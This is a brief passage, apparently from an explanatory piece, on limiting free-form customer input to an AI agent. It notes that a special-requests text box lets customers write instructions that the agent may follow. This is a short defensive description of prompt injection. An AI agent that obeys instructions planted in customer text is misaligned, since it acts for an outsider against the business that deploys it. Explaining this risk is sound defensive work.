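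The resulting model would apply only to that wording, so the owner should have customers fill in a form instead of typing whatever they like. Even then, a single text box for special requests brings the problem back, because a customer could write instructions in it that the agent follows, and the user can't list in advance everything a customer might write.
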